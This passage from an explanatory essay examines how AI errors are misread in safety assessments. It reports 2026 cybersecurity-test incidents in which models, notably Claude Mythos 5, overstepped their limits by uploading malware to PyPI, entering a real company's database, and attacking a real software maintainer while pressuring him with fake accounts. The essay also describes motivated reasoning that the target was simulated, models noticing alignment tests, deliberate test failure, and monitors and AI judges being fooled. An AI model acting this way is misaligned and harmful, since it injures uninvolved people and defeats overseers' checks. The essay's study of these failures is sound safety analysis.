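If reviewers accept 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted rate is 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below the automatic test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. Nearly a third of the apparent gap was therefore due to reviewers who would also have rejected good human work.

METR doesn't call the remaining 24 points a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a fix after a reviewer objects. METR also thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems with style and conventions. But even if better prompts would have improved the fixes, a project that merged every fix that passed the tests would have taken in a lot of poor code. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and the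 gap may be quite different for models from late 2026. Maintainers would have to review those models' fixes too, because higher scores on the automatic tests can't show whether the gap has closed.

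## How misread errors have distorted safety assessments

Conspicuous blunders can mislead people about safety in two opposite ways. Some people conclude that a system that makes such silly errors can't be dangerous, while others conclude that a system this capable can't make errors that matter. In 2026, a series of cybersecurity tests went wrong in ways that count against both conclusions.

### Too silly to be dangerous

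In an October 2024 Wall Street Journal interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said leading AI systems were less intelligent than a house cat. He called the fear that they would soon be dangerously powerful "complete B.S." He argued mainly that language models lacked abilities such as planning and lasting memory, but people usually cite silly answers as evidence that such abilities are missing.

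Gary Marcus, who had helped to collect GPT-3's failures, drew a different conclusion from them. In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued that a mediocre and unreliable system can do serious damage if enough people use it and it has enough access to the world.

Inferring harmlessness from silly mistakes works tolerably well for people, because their abilities are correlated. It fails for AI systems with uneven abilities, because a system can lack many abilities and still have the ones a particular harm requires. Breaking into a company's database requires reading code and finding flaws in it, not counting coffee mugs, so a model that miscounts mugs may be just as good at breaking in. Failure at the relevant skills would be better evidence, but a poor test set-up can cause that too, as it did when GPT-4 Turbo scored close to zero on security problems it could solve. A system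 can also fail a test deliberately, so a low score does not by itself establish that the system is safe.

Sometimes the blunder itself causes the harm. In one incident that Anthropic analysed in September 2026, its model Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company in an exercise. It found a real company with the same name, mistook it for the target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A basic check of whether the attack was authorised would have prevented this. The model would have done less damage if it had been worse at hacking or had made fewer elementary errors.

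### Whether small errors stop long plans

A better argument for harmlessness is that serious harm usually takes many steps, and a system that makes occasional mistakes may never complete them all. LeCun gave the arithmetic in a 2023 talk, although he was discussing long answers rather than attacks. If each of 500 steps independently has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that they all go right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

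The argument had some support in 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to carry out most of an espionage operation. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes reported logins that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

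But this calculation treats every error as fatal. If the agent notices and repairs 95% of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to 0.05% per step, and the chance of getting through 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 78%. An attacker can also often start again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 88%, provided that the failed attempts don't alert the victim.

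By late 2026, the argument was much weaker in the area where people had tested it most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated networks for practising attacks, called cyber ranges. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range AISI had built.

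One run by Claude Mythos 5 shows in more detail how an agent can get past its own failures. As an exercise, Anthropic had assigned the model to obtain a secret piece of data from a fictional company, and had told it that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration gave it access anyway. The model soon began trying to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It needed an account to do that, and more than a thousand of its actions went to failed attempts to get one. It published the software after about 1,400 actions. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked a login, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

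At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing all 1,881 actions in that run without an error is about 1 in 160 million. The model made a great many errors, but it could keep trying. It apparently never finished the exercise, because the session timed out while it was preparing another upload. Its failures may well have kept it from its goal, but they didn't protect the company whose database it entered.

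### An honest mistake or disregard?

Throughout that run, the model called the internet a simulation in its written reasoning. Taken at face value, this is a conspicuous blunder, because it means a model capable of breaking into a security company couldn't tell that the company was real.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. By then it knew of four incidents and had searched about 481 million records of model activity without finding another as severe.

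Changing the evidence can help distinguish confusion from disregard. A model that is confused about whether the target is real should stop once it is clear that it is. If the model disregards the question, better evidence should change what it writes but not what it does.

To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run with altered evidence. In replays that began when the model was about to commit to the upload, signs of a real system raised how often it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of replays either way, which is consistent with disregard. But disregard doesn't fully explain the model's behavior, because it never continued with the upload as planned when a line of output stated outright that the machine was on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, though, it looked for a simulated way to do the same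 thing.

The model was also able to recognise real systems. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, and they judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. Its failures to use this ability always let it carry on.

### Telling the model that the target is real

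AISI had a similar incident in July 2026, except that it had deliberately given the models internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

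AISI was more cautious in August than Anthropic had been in July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI researchers saying they were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". They then ran experiments to find out.

Long runs don't fit into a model's working context, so the software periodically replaces the older record with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary and inserted up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue on a simulated internet, and separately asked it whether an attack would harm a real person.

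After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 replays. The true rate could be a little below 90%, but the result is not consistent with a model that usually stops. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

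Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would hurt someone. This result depends partly on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all made by Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers keep in their projects. In 12%, it cited the date being in 2026, although the year really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the model to continue, whereas a confused reader should make mistakes in both directions. Mythos 5 also gave such reasons more often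 than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of general ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably directed at finishing the task.

The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, and a model that reaches the right answer has less need for bad arguments. The replays also began in the middle of an attack, which may have made continuing more likely. Anthropic found such an effect when it inserted a reminder that only the named systems were part of the task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. This may also help explain why one blunt line stopped the upload in Anthropic's replays while 16 additions to a summary failed in AISI's, though the two incidents differ in other ways.

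Whether one calls the behaviour disregard or momentum, it needs a different remedy from confusion. If Mythos 5 had been confused, testers could have prevented the attack by labelling real targets more clearly. The replays suggest that clearer information would often have changed the model's answers without stopping the attack on the maintainer.

Others blamed the test. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, given that AISI had left internet access on and turned safeguards off. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. These conditions largely explain why the attacks were possible, and Anthropic likewise thinks its own incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. But the test conditions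 don't explain why a model would continue after being told that its target was an uninvolved person. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

### Two zeros that mean different things

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where the models could attack an outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it held back.

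| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
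| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into difficulties or expected to. Taking its zero as a sign of good character would be the first misreading, since a more capable model might get past the same difficulties. The rate did rise with each later OpenAI model in the table. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret, however, because in 89% of its runs the model wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated.

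The zero for Opus 5.5 is more encouraging but has its own weakness. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often, and may have behaved better partly because they had noticed they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

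### Too strong to make errors that matter

When Lee Sedol announced his retirement from professional Go in 2019, he described AI as an "entity that cannot be defeated". Three years later, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, was beating the Go program KataGo. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* admits that its author had been "utterly certain" that such programs had robustly learned basic concepts like whether a group of stones is alive. That seemed safe to assume because Go has few concepts and people can't play without these.

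A milder version of this assumption influenced AISI's tests. The testers had not instructed the models to avoid deceiving people outside the exercise. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. Good behaviour in most tests is evidence only about situations like the ones tested. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

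The Go results were used in the safety debate as a counterexample to the idea that more capable systems are more robust. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), written for the research organisation FAR AI by the team behind the KataGo attack, notes that some people had expected vulnerabilities to disappear once systems became capable enough. This does not hold as a general rule, because a superhuman Go program can lose to an amateur.

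Gleave and colleagues were especially worried about safeguards that rely on AI judges. Many proposals for training a powerful system use such a judge to score the system's outputs, and training then favours whatever scores well. If the judge has a weakness like KataGo's, the system can score better by exploiting it than by doing what people want. The program that beat KataGo learned this way, by exploiting one fixed opponent.

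One objection is that real judges need not stay fixed. If people keep checking the system's outputs and retraining the judge, the system's latest trick stops working, and the result is extra human labour rather than disaster. This is convincing for work that people can check, but much less so for work too complicated for them, because nobody would recognise the trick, and that is the work for which an AI judge would be most useful.

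A different type of network shared KataGo's weakness, and one suspected cause, the rarity of dangerous rings in training, has parallels wherever training leaves out rare situations. Even so, it is fair to object that the weakness may come from peculiarities of Go. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked in 2023 whether KataGo had one or two bugs that further training could remove or a huge number of them. The failed repairs since then favour the second, more worrying answer for Go, but they can't establish how many gaps a judge of written answers has, or how easily a system in training would find them.

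The attack on KataGo also took millions of practice games against a copy that couldn't learn. Few outside attackers get that much access to a closed system. But a system in training gets that much access to its judge if the same judge scores it millions of times, so the comparison with Go fits training better than it fits outside attacks.

The 2026 incidents provide evidence about AI judges outside of board games. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards, looking for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's bad arguments that the environment was simulated. The model had used these arguments to justify its own actions, and nothing suggests that it had trained against the monitors or was trying to fool them. The filters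 that Anthropic puts on its released models to block cyberattacks would have stopped all three incidents, but the testers had switched them off.
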